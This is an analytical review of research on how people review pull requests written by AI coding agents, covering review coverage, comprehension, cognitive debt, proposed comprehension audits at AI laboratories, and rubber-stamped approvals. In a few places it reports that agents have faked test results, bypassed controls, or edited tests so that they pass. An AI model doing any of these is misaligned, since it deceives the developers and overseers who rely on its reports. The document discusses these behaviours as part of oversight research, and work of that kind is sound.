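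Rejections do carry some information about the code. In Ehsani and colleagues' model, each additional failed check lowered the odds of a merge by about 15%. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) compared 483 rejected pull requests with 2,035 accepted ones, all with review comments. Security concerns came up in 5.6% of the rejected pull requests and 3.1% of the accepted ones. The difference is real, but something other than security must explain nearly all the rejections.

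### What people change before a merge

Revisions give researchers more detail about the code because they show what somebody thought was worth changing. Watanabe and colleagues found that 54.9% of merged Claude Code pull requests had a single commit, compared with 58.5% of the matched group, but the difference was not statistically significant. They describe these single-commit pull requests as accepted without modification, though someone may have corrected the code privately before committing it.

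Of the 475 merged Claude Code pull requests, 214 had later commits. The researchers sorted these by purpose, and a pull request could have several:

| Purpose of the revision | Share of the 214 revised pull requests |
|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 47.7% |
| Documentation | 29.0% |
| Restructuring code | 27.1% |
| Style | 23.4% |
| Tests | 16.4% |

About one in five merged pull requests (102 of 475) contained a bug that somebody fixed between opening and merging. In one of them, the agent's version only showed a warning and carried on after certain file operations failed, and the revision made the program stop instead. The one-in-five figure is good evidence that Claude Code's first versions often have faults. It doesn't establish that they have more faults than people's, because the matched group has no equivalent breakdown.

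The later commits also don't establish Watanabe and colleagues' claim that human oversight is essential. They treat these commits as the work of reviewers, but they counted every commit after the first, including any from the author. Claude was a named co-author of 34% of those commits. In some cases the developer may have noticed a bug and asked the agent to fix it, and in others the agent may have found the bug during further testing.

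A revision can also be a good sign. Nachuma and Zibran read 60 pull requests closely, half of them merged. In all 30 merged cases, reviewers gave specific feedback and the agent made changes that met it. Of the 30 unmerged cases, 10 failed over disagreements about design and 7 because the solution was incomplete. But Nachuma and Zibran chose some of the cases deliberately, so we can't infer from their sample how common such exchanges are. Peralta and colleagues' larger sample suggests that they are rare. Only 28 of the 364 merged pull requests had feedback followed by revisions from the agent, and in another 28 a reviewer added commits directly. These interventions commonly dealt with missing tests, configuration or local conventions rather than the main function of the code.

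Reviewer involvement also varies widely by product. Reviewers visibly took part in 29 of 49 merged Copilot pull requests and in 1 of 167 from Codex, whose users tend to make corrections before the pull request is created.

### What happens to the code after the merge

Popescu and colleagues tried a measure that doesn't depend on the reviewer's decision. They took 1,560 commits from merged pull requests for each of five agents, and the same number from people, and checked which lines survived unchanged three days, one week and three weeks later. They also measured churn (the share of lines in the affected files that later commits added or altered) and the share of lines that later commits deleted.

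At all three points, human commits were more likely than any agent's to have every added line intact. After three days, nearly half of the human commits still did. Agents' commits also had more churn and slightly more deletion. Claude Code's had the most churn, and most of the rework for all the agents came within the first few days.

The paper concludes that agent-written code is "significantly less likely to be retained". The differences are statistically significant but small. The researchers measured their size with Cliff's delta, which is 0 when two groups overlap completely and 1 when they don't overlap at all. It was between 0.05 and 0.14 for survival, and between about 0.04 and 0.29 for churn and deletion.

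Part of the difference in survival may come from the size of the changes. The median pull request in this study had about 60 changed lines if a person opened it and 376 if it came from Claude Code. If every new line had an independent 1% chance of being altered within three days, whoever wrote it, a commit with 60 new lines would have a 55% chance of surviving unchanged, and one with 376 would have a 2% chance. Real edits come in clusters, so this exaggerates the effect, but large commits are clearly less likely to pass a test that requires every line to survive.

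Low survival may also reflect changes made during review. The researchers generally used the first commit in each pull request, because it was most likely to be the agent's own work, and measured survival from that commit rather than from the merge. When a review took several days, some of the later changes could therefore be revisions that a reviewer had asked for, in which case low survival would be a sign that review was working.

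The study also didn't separate bug fixes from other reasons for changing code. A developer building something new with an agent will rewrite much of it within a week, even if the first version worked. Nachuma and Zibran decided against using reverts, in which a team undoes an earlier change, as a main outcome because teams revert changes when they redesign something as well as when a change causes trouble. Three weeks is too short to find out whether code is hard to maintain, which may only become clear when somebody has to change it a year later.

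## Coverage and depth: how much of an agent's change people examine

Researchers measure review coverage and depth to try to find out whether anybody read a change before it was merged, because neither the merge nor the later survival of the code shows this. Review coverage is the share of pull requests that received at least one review from a person other than the author. Review depth is how closely that person examined the change. Researchers can't observe depth directly, so they infer it from comments, rounds of revision or time.

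Coverage can rise while depth falls. Suppose a team merges ten pull requests a week, and colleagues review six of them and leave three comments on each. The team then requires approval for every pull request without giving anybody more time to review. Now all ten get a review, with one comment each. Coverage has risen from 60% to 100%, but total comments have fallen from 18 to 10.

Coverage and depth also diverge in real data. In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) collected 174,567 pull requests with no detected agent from repositories in the AIDev dataset. They compared people who had written much of a repository's existing code (main owners) with people who had written none of it (non-owners). Merged pull requests from non-owners had lower coverage, with 23% receiving no response from another person compared with 15% for main owners, but slightly greater depth as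 measured by the average number of reviews (5.5 against 5.0).

### How the usual measures mislead

The simplest measure is whether a pull request had any human review. An approval without comments counts the same under this measure whether it came after an hour's reading or after two seconds. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) instead count every pull request without comments as unreviewed, because they had no way to tell a silent approval from no review. Gao and colleagues found a response from another person on 79% of closed pull requests with no detected agent, while Duma and colleagues found visible human participation in 31% of 5,574 human-written ones. Both samples come from AIDev repositories. They differ in other ways, but the definitions probably explain much of the gap.

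The number of comments per pull request includes many that don't reflect any examination of the code. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) collected 9,403 review comments on accepted agent pull requests, but kept only 2,735 after removing bot comments, non-English comments, and trivial ones such as "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). The number can also be low for good code, since someone who closely reads a correct ten-line fix may have nothing to say.

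Measuring comments per thousand changed lines adjusts for the size of a change, but not every line needs the same attention. Four comments on a 200-line change is a rate of 20 per thousand lines. If the change also includes 1,800 automatically generated lines, the same four comments give a rate of 2 per thousand, and review depth seems to have fallen by 90%.

A pull request can go through more rounds of revision because the reviewer is demanding or because the author keeps misunderstanding the feedback. An agent may need five rounds to resolve something a capable colleague would resolve in one. The number of rounds also excludes any corrections that the agent's user requested before opening the pull request.

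The time from opening a pull request to deciding on it is mostly waiting. A pull request that stays open for three days may get five minutes of reading. Very short times are more informative because they are too short for a review on GitHub, though the author may have read the code beforehand. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that projects merged 9.6% of agent pull requests within two minutes and without any recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of human ones.

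None of these measures captures a reviewer's decision not to start a review. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, and respondents said their willingness to review AI-written work depended on things like a limited scope, evidence of testing and a person who would answer questions. If a maintainer looks at a pull request, finds none of these and moves on, the pull request appears to have had no review.

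### Pull requests that nobody else responded to

Gao and colleagues divided agent pull requests into those from an agent's own bot account and those that people opened under their own names. They compared both groups with pull requests from the same repositories and period in which they detected no agent. They identified code owners from the record of who last edited each line, and ranked them by how much code they owned.

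| Who opened the pull request | Merged pull requests | No comment or review from another person |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's bot account | 4,751 | 2% |
| Person with an agent, top half of code owners | 4,953 | 61% |
| Person with an agent, lower half of code owners | 692 | 58% |
| Person with an agent, no code ownership | 13,618 | 87% |
| No agent detected, top half of code owners | 54,261 | 15% |
| No agent detected, lower half of code owners | 5,385 | 23% |
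| No agent detected, no code ownership | 80,396 | 23% |

Much of the large gap between 2% and the figures for people with agents probably comes from who counts as the author. A developer's check of her own agent's work can count as another person's response when a bot opened the pull request, but not when she opened it herself. Codex dominates the group of people with agents, and its users usually open pull requests under their own names. The table shows that a second person seldom leaves a response on pull requests in this group, but not how often the person who opened them read the code.

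Gao and colleagues claim that non-owners who use agents get less scrutiny than core developers. On average, non-owners' merged pull requests were open for a little over four hours (0.18 days), compared with about a day for the main code owners. Someone with permission to merge must have accepted each one, and it seems at least as likely that many of these "non-owners" were the projects' own developers as that they were strangers. It would be alarming if popular projects were accepting strangers' agent-written code this way. The study measured ownership just before each repository's first agent pull request, so anyone who joined later counted as a non-owner. It also did not link different usernames that belonged to the same person. Gao and colleagues suggest that non-owners mostly used agents for easy tasks, but they did not test this explanation.

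*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) describes much the same pull requests in more reassuring terms. It covers 25,264 pull requests from Copilot, Codex and Claude Code that 2,361 repositories closed or merged between May and July 2025. It reports "single-human oversight", meaning that one person reviewed the work, with or without committing code to it, for 88.7% of them, although its counts give 87%.

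Raida and Hou use "oversight" loosely, counting people who only merged or closed a pull request as well as those who reviewed, commented or committed code. Duma and colleagues drew their sample from a subset of 33,596 agent pull requests and found human review comments on only 5,350 of the full subset. Even if all 5,350 were among the 21,964 that Raida and Hou say one person oversaw, at least three-quarters of the 21,964 would have no such comment. The finding is better evidence that most agent pull requests were each handled by one person than that this person examined them.

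Often there may have been nobody else to ask for a review. A project with one developer has no coverage by definition, even if that developer reads every change carefully. Projects with one to five contributors made up 15% of Raida and Hou's repositories and averaged 50 agent pull requests each, while larger projects averaged about six. These averages don't quite match the paper's total, but they imply that the small projects produced roughly half to two-thirds of the pull requests.

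The choice of repositories also makes a large difference in Duma and colleagues' data. Across all 33,596 agent pull requests, 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had only AI reviewers, leaving 16% with visible human participation. In repositories that also had human-written pull requests in the sample, the share with visible human participation was 30.1% for agents' pull requests and 30.8% for people's. In the remaining repositories it was 10%. This suggests that low coverage partly reflects the projects that use agents heavily, rather than a response to agents' code. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* supports this. In its statistical model, differences between repositories account for 77% of the variation in an agent pull request's underlying chance of getting any review or comment.

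### What happens when people do comment

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict all this. The study covers 278,790 conversations attached to particular lines of code, from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

The result covers only conversations, so it leaves out pull requests that people merged without discussion. It compares 6,519 conversations that people started on agents' code with 116,874 on code classed as human-written. Zhong and colleagues identified agent code by the account that opened the pull request, so they counted Codex pull requests under a person's name as human. Those make up most of the unreviewed pull requests in Gao and colleagues' data.

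| Study | What it counted | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 23,765 closed pull requests from people using agents | 75% had no response from another person |
| Gao and colleagues | 8,596 closed pull requests from agents' bot accounts | 1% had no response from a person |
| Duma and colleagues | 33,596 agent pull requests from both kinds of account | 84% had no visible human review |
| Zhong and colleagues | 6,519 conversations that people started on pull requests from bot accounts | 11.8% more rounds than on human-written code |

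These findings can all be true at once. Suppose people discuss 20 of 100 agent pull requests and 80 of 100 human ones, with one conversation per discussed pull request. If conversations average 2.24 rounds on agent code and 2 rounds on human code, those on agent code are 12% longer. But the agent pull requests get about 45 rounds of discussion in total, while the human ones get 160.

Longer conversations also aren't necessarily deeper. Zhong and colleagues found that conversations between people about human-written code led to related code changes more often than those involving an AI agent. Some of the extra rounds may be people operating the tool. In the repositories with both kinds of pull request, Duma and colleagues classed 26% of people's comments on agents' work as instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% of those on human-written pull requests. Someone who asks for a particular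 bug to be fixed may have read the code carefully, but a person can write "fix the failed check" without reading any code. The study's remaining category, "human review", accounts for 66% of people's comments on agents' work, but it includes remarks like "thanks" and "done" as well as serious criticism.

*Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* used a language model to sort 19,450 line comments on 3,177 agent pull requests into 12 themes. The model produced usable output for 19,007 of the comments.

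| Main theme of the comment | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Features, logic and correct function | 38.5% |
| Restructuring and removing redundant code | 14.0% |
| Documentation | 11.4% |
| Style and formatting | 10.3% |
| Undoing changes | 10.0% |
| Testing | just over 5% |
| Security | 2.9% |

The other five themes, including performance and build settings, each had 3.3% or less. The table may mostly describe what AI reviewers say, so it is weak evidence that human reviewers concentrate on whether the code works. AI reviewers wrote 72% of the review comments Duma and colleagues counted in the same AIDev subset, and the paper doesn't describe removing their comments. The table also covers only about 9% of the agent pull requests in that subset and has no comparison group of human-written pull requests.

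Farrag excluded bots' comments and asked how often people point to existing code outside the change. This matters because an agent may write a new function when the repository already has one that does the same thing, and a reviewer who reads only the diff won't notice. In one case, a reviewer wrote only that the agent should use a particular helper function, which was in a file the pull request hadn't touched.

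Farrag found that 6.5% of 92,042 comments on agent pull requests named an existing file, function or other item outside the change. He detected these references automatically by looking up the names in each repository. When he looked up the same names in unrelated repositories of similar size, about 1% of comments matched by chance. His method also missed about 40% of the real references. After allowing for both errors, the true share may be nearer 9%.

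The odds that a review comment on an agent pull request named something outside the change rose by about 35% with each tenfold increase in the number of code files in the repository. Human-written pull requests in the same repositories showed a similar rise, and Farrag found no robust difference between the two. At least some reviewers of agents' work therefore use knowledge of the wider codebase. But Farrag studied only pull requests that had review comments, and he cites a study by Khelifi and colleagues in which the median pull request had no line comments, whether an agent or a person wrote it.

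### Two years in AI developers' repositories

Most of the evidence so far comes from a few months of 2025. Bodkin and colleagues cover a longer period, from early 2024 to June 2026. They propose auditing whether developers understand their systems, and they use review data as a rough indicator of human attention. Their sample includes 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that do prominent AI work, but not the leading AI companies' private code. They count a pull request as reviewed even if it was approved without comment.

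Bodkin and colleagues separated out 42 "fleet" accounts based on volume alone. Each had at least 300 pull requests merged in one of the quarters studied, or about five every working day, whereas the median Google developer in 2016 made three changes a week. The paper describes these as accounts that use automation, but Bodkin and colleagues did not check whether AI wrote the code, so the accounts may not belong to people running many agents.

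In the table below, the last two rows are worked out from the paper's monthly totals.

| | No detected AI, early 2024 | No detected AI, June 2026 | Detected AI, June 2026 | Fleet accounts, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests with a human review | 77% | 79% | 71% | 20% |
| Human line comments per thousand lines, if reviewed | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Changed lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 | 732 |
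| Human line comments per reviewed pull request | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

For pull requests with no detected AI, coverage stayed near 80% while comments per thousand lines more than halved. Bodkin and colleagues say this suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, which is plausible. However, comments per reviewed pull request fell by only about a quarter, and the rest of the decline came from larger pull requests. Even before agents existed, reviewers at Google left fewer comments per line on large changes. Some of the extra lines may also be generated files, which the study included, and AI reviewers may have caught problems that people would once have commented on. Still, if people receive more code and comment on it less, a typical line probably gets less human attention than before.

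In June 2026, reviewed pull requests with and without detected AI involvement both averaged 1.1 comments, so these data don't show that people comment less because AI was involved. The two groups differed in comments per thousand lines because their pull requests differed in size.

In the median month between October 2025 and June 2026, the review rate for pull requests with detected AI was 8.1 percentage points lower than for those without, though the monthly gap varied from 1 to 18 points. The gap disappears when Bodkin and colleagues weight each repository by its number of core contributors. For example, two repositories might each merge 100 AI pull requests. In one, 40 contributors review 80 of them, and in the other, two contributors review 20. Coverage is 50% if every pull request counts equally, but 77% if each repository is weighted by its number of contributors.

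The weighted result suggests that in the projects where most contributors work, people review AI pull requests about as often as other pull requests. In June 2026, both rates were 78%, although the margin of error was wide enough that they could differ by several percentage points. The unweighted rate is more useful for judging how much code enters projects without a second reader, because it counts an unread change to a two-person project the same as one to a large project. For AI pull requests, the weighted and unweighted rates both include some checks by the person who directed the agent.

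Fleet accounts have by far the lowest coverage. It fell from about 49% in early 2024 to 20% in June 2026, partly because the mix of active repositories changed. Among the 332 repositories active in every quarter studied, coverage of fleet accounts was still 44% in June 2026.

The growth of these accounts nevertheless lowered the overall rate. Their share of merged pull requests rose from 4.7% in early 2024 to 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The paper's monthly counts, added together, show that overall coverage fell from 76% to 69%, even though coverage of other people's pull requests without detected AI barely changed. Of the roughly 45,500 pull requests merged without a human review in that last quarter, 38% came from fleet accounts and 16% from other people's detected AI work. The remaining 47% had no detected AI, though some must contain agent-written code that went undetected.

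## Comprehension: whether anyone understands the change

A reviewer's comments and approvals don't reliably show whether she understood a change. Someone understands a change if she can explain, unaided, what it does, why the project needs it and what it may affect. A developer who helped plan a feature may understand a colleague's code after reading it for two minutes without commenting, while a newcomer may spend an hour on the same code, write ten comments and still not understand it. The only direct way to find out is to ask the reviewer, which researchers who work from GitHub's records can't do.

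### How reviewers come to understand a change

Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Code Review Comprehension*, watched ten experienced reviewers think aloud while working through 25 pull requests from their own queues. They describe reviewers as building a mental model with three layers. The specification is what the change is meant to achieve, the implementation is what the code does, and the annotation is the reviewer's knowledge of which part of the code serves which goal. For the web shop's page-count bug, the specification is that customers never reach an empty last page, the implementation is the corrected arithmetic, and the annotation is knowing that this line removes the empty page.

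In 23 of the 25 reviews, the reviewer began by gathering context, usually from the title and description and often from the bug report. Reviewers used this to form an idea of what the code ought to look like, then compared it with the actual code. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) summarises research in which reviewers most needed to know the reason for a change and got it mainly from the description.

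Reviewers mostly read small changes from top to bottom. When a change had more than roughly 180 changed lines, some instead started with the easy files, while others looked for the core of the change and followed the data and the order of execution from there into the rest of the code. Many split the change into chunks, such as individual commits or functional areas. Reviewers who work in chunks can miss how the parts fit together, so in two reviews the reviewer finished by reading everything in order. To find out what else a change might affect, reviewers looked at the surrounding code, and in four reviews they ran the program.

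The ten reviewers didn't always aim to understand a change fully. One team lead said he trusted the automated tests when a pull request was really big. Reviewers also treated tests and documentation as easy material that needed less effort, which is risky when an agent can edit the tests until they pass. Ordinary reviewers probably understand less than these ten, who were unusually good at reviewing. One of them also admitted to being more thorough than usual because someone was watching.

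Human authors used to supply much of the understanding that reviewers lacked. Half of the ten reviewers stressed the value of agreeing on an approach with the author beforehand, and Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues argue that what the author and reviewers understand together can matter more than what any one reviewer does. The author could contribute because she had written the code, and writing even messy code forces a developer to form at least a partial idea of how it works, as Storey (2026) points out in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*. So she could usually say whether she had thought about a search that finds nothing. Someone who submits an agent's code may not know, as Newman and colleagues' respondents often found. The reviewer can ask the agent instead, but then has to check its answer against the code.

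### Understanding only part of it

Suppose a reviewer understands every line of the page-count fix but doesn't know why anybody wanted it. He can confirm that forty results now produce two pages, find mistakes in the code, suggest a clearer variable name and learn how it all works. But he can't notice that the fix solves the wrong problem. If customers were complaining about a page that was empty because everything on it had sold out, he will approve correct arithmetic that leaves them just as annoyed. He also can't take much responsibility for the decision to make the change.

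Suppose the author knows exactly what customers complained about but hasn't read any of the agent's code. She can open the search page and see whether the problem is gone, a useful check that the first reviewer could not have made. She can also take responsibility for the decision. But she will miss any fault that doesn't show up when she tries the page, and she can't improve the code or teach anybody how it works. Managers have long been in this position, but they could ask the person who wrote the code.

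These two people could fill most of each other's gaps by talking. If they don't talk, each may assume the other has checked the rest.

A reviewer who has read only an AI summary may sound as if he understands everything. If the summary is accurate, he at least knows that the change happened and roughly why. But he can find only the defects that the summary reveals. If the agent changed a test to expect the wrong number of pages and the summary mentions only "updated tests", he has no way of noticing, and his approval isn't an independent check of that change. Storey warns that AI-generated explanations can give a team the appearance of understanding and make a lack of it harder to detect. Like a description, a summary can still be a good place to start, provided the reviewer then compares it with the code.

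### What reviewers say they need

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about how they judge pull requests from people and pull requests generated mainly by AI. Each answered matching questions about both types, and 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. The respondents are apparently the same as in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

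| Share of respondents who reported | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Low or very low initial trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour as the usual grounds for approval | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Their own reasoning through critical cases as the usual grounds | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Blocking approval if part of the change stays uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
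| Approving anyway and noting the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Running or inspecting tests to verify difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Asking for clarification of difficult logic | 70.9% | 50.0% |
| Rewriting part of the logic to verify it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review | 14.6% | 29.3% |

About 65% of respondents trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones, 24% trusted them equally, and 11% trusted them more. Experience made little difference. Most respondents (78%) relied on the author's track record when reviewing a colleague's work. When the work was AI-written, 58% relied on the expertise of the person who prompted the AI, and 32% on the tool's reputation. Of all respondents, 61% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written changes.

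More respondents used tests to examine AI-written code, but fewer accepted them as grounds for approval. This may be because tests help reviewers investigate the code but can share its mistakes. An agent that misunderstood the page-count bug could write a test based on the same misunderstanding, and the test would pass. Respondents wanted to work through the critical cases themselves, which requires understanding at least that part of the change.

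Respondents reported using about three ways of verifying difficult logic whether a person or an AI agent wrote the change, and missing tests were about equally likely to make them stop in either case. When they ranked eight review activities by time spent, they put running the code higher for AI-written changes and put understanding the purpose from the description, writing feedback and considering the design lower. The rankings don't show whether they spent fewer minutes on these last three activities. If they did, they were cutting back on the parts of review that spread knowledge and keep code maintainable.

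For AI-written changes, 34% of respondents considered a statement like "I can explain and maintain this change" one of the most useful things to receive in advance, compared with 16% for human-written changes. The share who wanted a named maintainer was about 13% for both. Respondents seem to care more about whether someone claims to understand the code than about who is named as its maintainer.

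Of the 225 people who answered an open question about what makes AI-written changes harder to approve, 158 described them as harder. Their most common reason, given by 41% of the 158, was that the AI lacked knowledge of the project. About 30% mentioned unclear intent or doubted that the person submitting the code understood it.

These answers are self-reported, and the questionnaire encouraged respondents to draw a contrast by putting each question about human-written changes just before its AI counterpart on the same page. Respondents may also have imagined larger or riskier changes when they thought about AI. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.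 The survey is good evidence of the standard reviewers think AI-written code should meet, but much weaker evidence that they apply it, especially as so few agent pull requests in the AIDev data had any visible human review.

### Cognitive debt and intent debt

Software engineers use "technical debt" for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. Storey proposes two more types: cognitive debt, the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system, and intent debt, the lack of written goals, constraints and reasons. In a later paper (*Cognitive Tours*, 2026), Storey describes cognitive debt as a state where nobody can confidently explain how the system works or predict the effect of a change.

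Both debts build up over many changes. If one developer approves a pull request without understanding it, little is lost as long as a colleague does understand it. After a hundred such approvals, there may be nobody left who knows how the search page works. If nobody wrote down why it works that way either, a new developer or an agent may be unable to find out.

Storey's main example is a team of students who were building a product quickly during a semester. By week eight, simple changes were causing unexpected failures. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. This shows what cognitive debt might look like, but it is one anecdote, and student teams had similar problems before AI. Storey accepts that developers have always worked with incomplete knowledge and that nobody needs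 to understand a whole system, but claims that AI lets the gaps grow faster and makes them harder to notice.

Gaps in a team's understanding may be hard to notice partly because of what Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt AI output with minimal scrutiny. According to Storey, Shaw and Nave found that this raises people's confidence even when the AI is wrong. If this applies to programmers, asking a team whether it understands its system is a poor test of whether it does.

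The best evidence concerns individuals. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study by Alakmeh and colleagues in which participants who let AI steer their work could complete tasks but were significantly worse at explaining them and at applying what they had learned in other contexts. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they were not significantly more efficient on average. Neither study tested reviewers, or whether a whole team loses its understanding over time.

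The evidence about teams is mostly anecdotal. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources, largely practitioners' accounts such as blog posts and company articles. The writers describe debt that builds up even when code works and tests pass, then makes debugging and maintenance harder. The review selected sources because they discussed the problem, so it can't show how common it is. Many accounts responded to a post by Storey, a co-author of the review, although the review excluded those that merely restated the post.

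Storey's suggested remedies include human code review and sessions in which developers explain code they didn't write. *Cognitive Tours* presents a prototype tool with guided tours of a system's user needs, design decisions, code and tests. AI suggests stops, and people decide what matters and write the explanation.

### An oral examination for AI laboratories

Bodkin and colleagues want to test understanding directly in the companies that build the most advanced AI models. They point out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also says its Claude models "lead" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task while a person supervises and approves the output. The person can do this without understanding the output. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

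Some of this code trains and tests the next models. A flaw in it can end up in a model, where it may be hard to detect and expensive to fix, because the company would have to retrain the model. Agents have sometimes faked test results or bypassed controls, and people who don't know what an agent has produced are less likely to notice. Rules that apply only at public release come too late for a model already working inside the company. Existing safety frameworks can require a pause when a model has dangerous abilities, but Bodkin and colleagues found none that requires a pause when staff no longer understand what they are building.

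They also claim that approval without comprehension is meaningless, which is too strong, since the author who tried out the search page made a useful check without reading the code. But trying out software is a weak check when its faults may not appear for months.

In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as a change to a training method, that may span hundreds of commits and many pull requests. They study it without telling the contributors, then call them to a meeting at short notice. The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to ninety minutes. Contributors can use tools to find and display their work, but not to produce answers. They have to show that they understood the work when they approved it, and at least one of them must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. They need to know the design, code and process thoroughly,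 but they don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does beyond what the field as a whole understands.

If the contributors fail, the company must stop work on that contribution and pause any release that depends on it, including internal use, until they show they have fixed the problem. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its permission to release anything. The proposal forbids punishing individuals, partly to give them less reason to bluff.

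Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional case, drafted by an AI model and edited by the researchers. A team has built a system that runs experiments, scores the resulting models and automatically promotes the best one. A colleague has reviewed every pull request, and all the tests pass. The auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the team lead says that the system leaves it out of the ranking. When the auditor asks to see where, a contributor finds that the code instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore have ranked first on filled-in scores, and nobody knows whether one has. The team fails the audit. Because the audit tests understanding rather than the quality of the work, an engineer in a second fictional case passes after handling an odd result badly, since he can explain what he did.

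### Cost, sampling and passing tests

No company has yet tried these audits. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, excluding onboarding and setting up access. That is roughly 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit, which a large AI company can afford. But the estimate leaves out the time staff would need to understand all of their work, since they might have to explain any part of it at short notice. This may be the largest burden, and staff may have to produce less as a result. The proposal's supporters partly intend this, but a company racing its competitors will see it as a drawback.

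Auditors can examine only a small sample. If a share *p* of contributions would fail and auditors pick *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, assuming that failures are independent and auditors always recognise them. At a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance. A 90% chance takes 22 audits at a failure rate of 10% and 45 at 5%.

A small random sample of audits can reveal that nobody understands some contributions, but it will miss most of them. If a company completes 1,000 contributions in a quarter and nobody understands 100 of them, 22 random audits will find about two, and the other 98 will go ahead. Audits can therefore show a company that understanding is declining, and the prospect of one may make people more careful, but they can't replace review of individual changes.

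A more basic objection is that understanding may be unnecessary if the tests pass. Storey notes that some practitioners already think so, and compare relying on tests to managers trusting their staff. Bodkin and colleagues reply that AI checks are no substitute for human understanding until they are proven adequate. This puts the whole burden of proof on those who would rely on AI checks. That is a reasonable default for a system that trains powerful AI models, but less so for a web shop that can fix a wrong page count in minutes.

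Tests also check only what somebody thought to test. The fictional team's tests passed because none covered unfinished runs, and METR's maintainers rejected many real fixes that had passed the automated grader. But those rejections don't show how much harm results when nobody understands code that happens to be correct. That probably depends on how soon someone has to change the code and how much damage a mistake would do. The proposed pilot wouldn't answer that question either. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the auditors found few gaps, either the staff understood their work or the audits were bad at detecting when they didn't.

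## Rubber-stamping: approval without examination

Rubber-stamping means approving a change without any examination that could have led the reviewer to reject it. A reviewer who only partly understands a change isn't necessarily rubber-stamping it, since they may still have checked it well enough to catch some faults.

Whether a reviewer is rubber-stamping must be judged against the changes that could have reached her. If a repository already blocks pull requests that fail tests, a reviewer who approves everything that passes is rubber-stamping, even though she would reject a failed one, because her approval adds nothing to the CI checks.

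Suppose one in ten changes is faulty. A reviewer who approves every good change and rejects half of the faulty ones will approve 95 out of 100, of which 5 (5.3%) are faulty. If she rubber-stamps all 100, 10% of the approved changes are faulty, and her approval carries no information about the code.

### Four approvals with the same record

Imagine four reviewers at the web shop each approve a small pull request without comment, ninety seconds after it arrives. Anna wrote the search page, so she reads the corrected line and its test. Ben's pull request corrects spelling on a help page, and he only checks the list of files to make sure nothing else has changed. Carla closely reads the change she is reviewing but doesn't notice that it breaks searches with no results. David clicks "approve" without opening the diff.

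Only David rubber-stamped, though his change may be good. Anna approved without comment after a proper review. Ben's review was light, but it suited the risk, and he would have stopped if the list had included the payment code. Carla made an honest mistake, and hers is the change that will cause trouble.

GitHub records the same information for every approval: an account, a version of the code, a decision and a time. More detailed logs would help a little, for example by showing that David never opened the diff. But they couldn't prove that someone who did open it was paying attention, because the definition of rubber-stamping depends on what that reviewer would have done with a different change.

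*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a similar case at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is technical lead. From 3 October 2026, every change to the main codebase needed an approval from an account other than the author's. Over the next two weeks, 71 of 263 merges (excluding those from a dependency bot) rested only on an approval that a coding agent had submitted through Manji's account. Sometimes he had made the decision and the agent passed it on. At other times he left the decision to an agent he had told to look for faults. Neither he nor GitHub recorded which approvals were which. The approvals he delegated weren't necessarily rubber stamps, since the agent could have objected, but they look exactly like approvals from a person who had read the code.

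### Why reviewers might stop looking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, applies the idea to code review. A reviewer may accept a flaw in the generated code, such as a duplicated routine, or overlook an omission, such as a missing test.

Spinellis also argues that reviewers get less warning than programmers when they don't understand code. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand usually fails if she doesn't understand it, but a reviewer can approve an agent's change that already passes its tests while wrongly believing she understands it. People tend to make the same mistake with machines like photocopiers, which they think they understand until somebody asks them to explain one. Spinellis applies this finding to code by analogy and doesn't test it.

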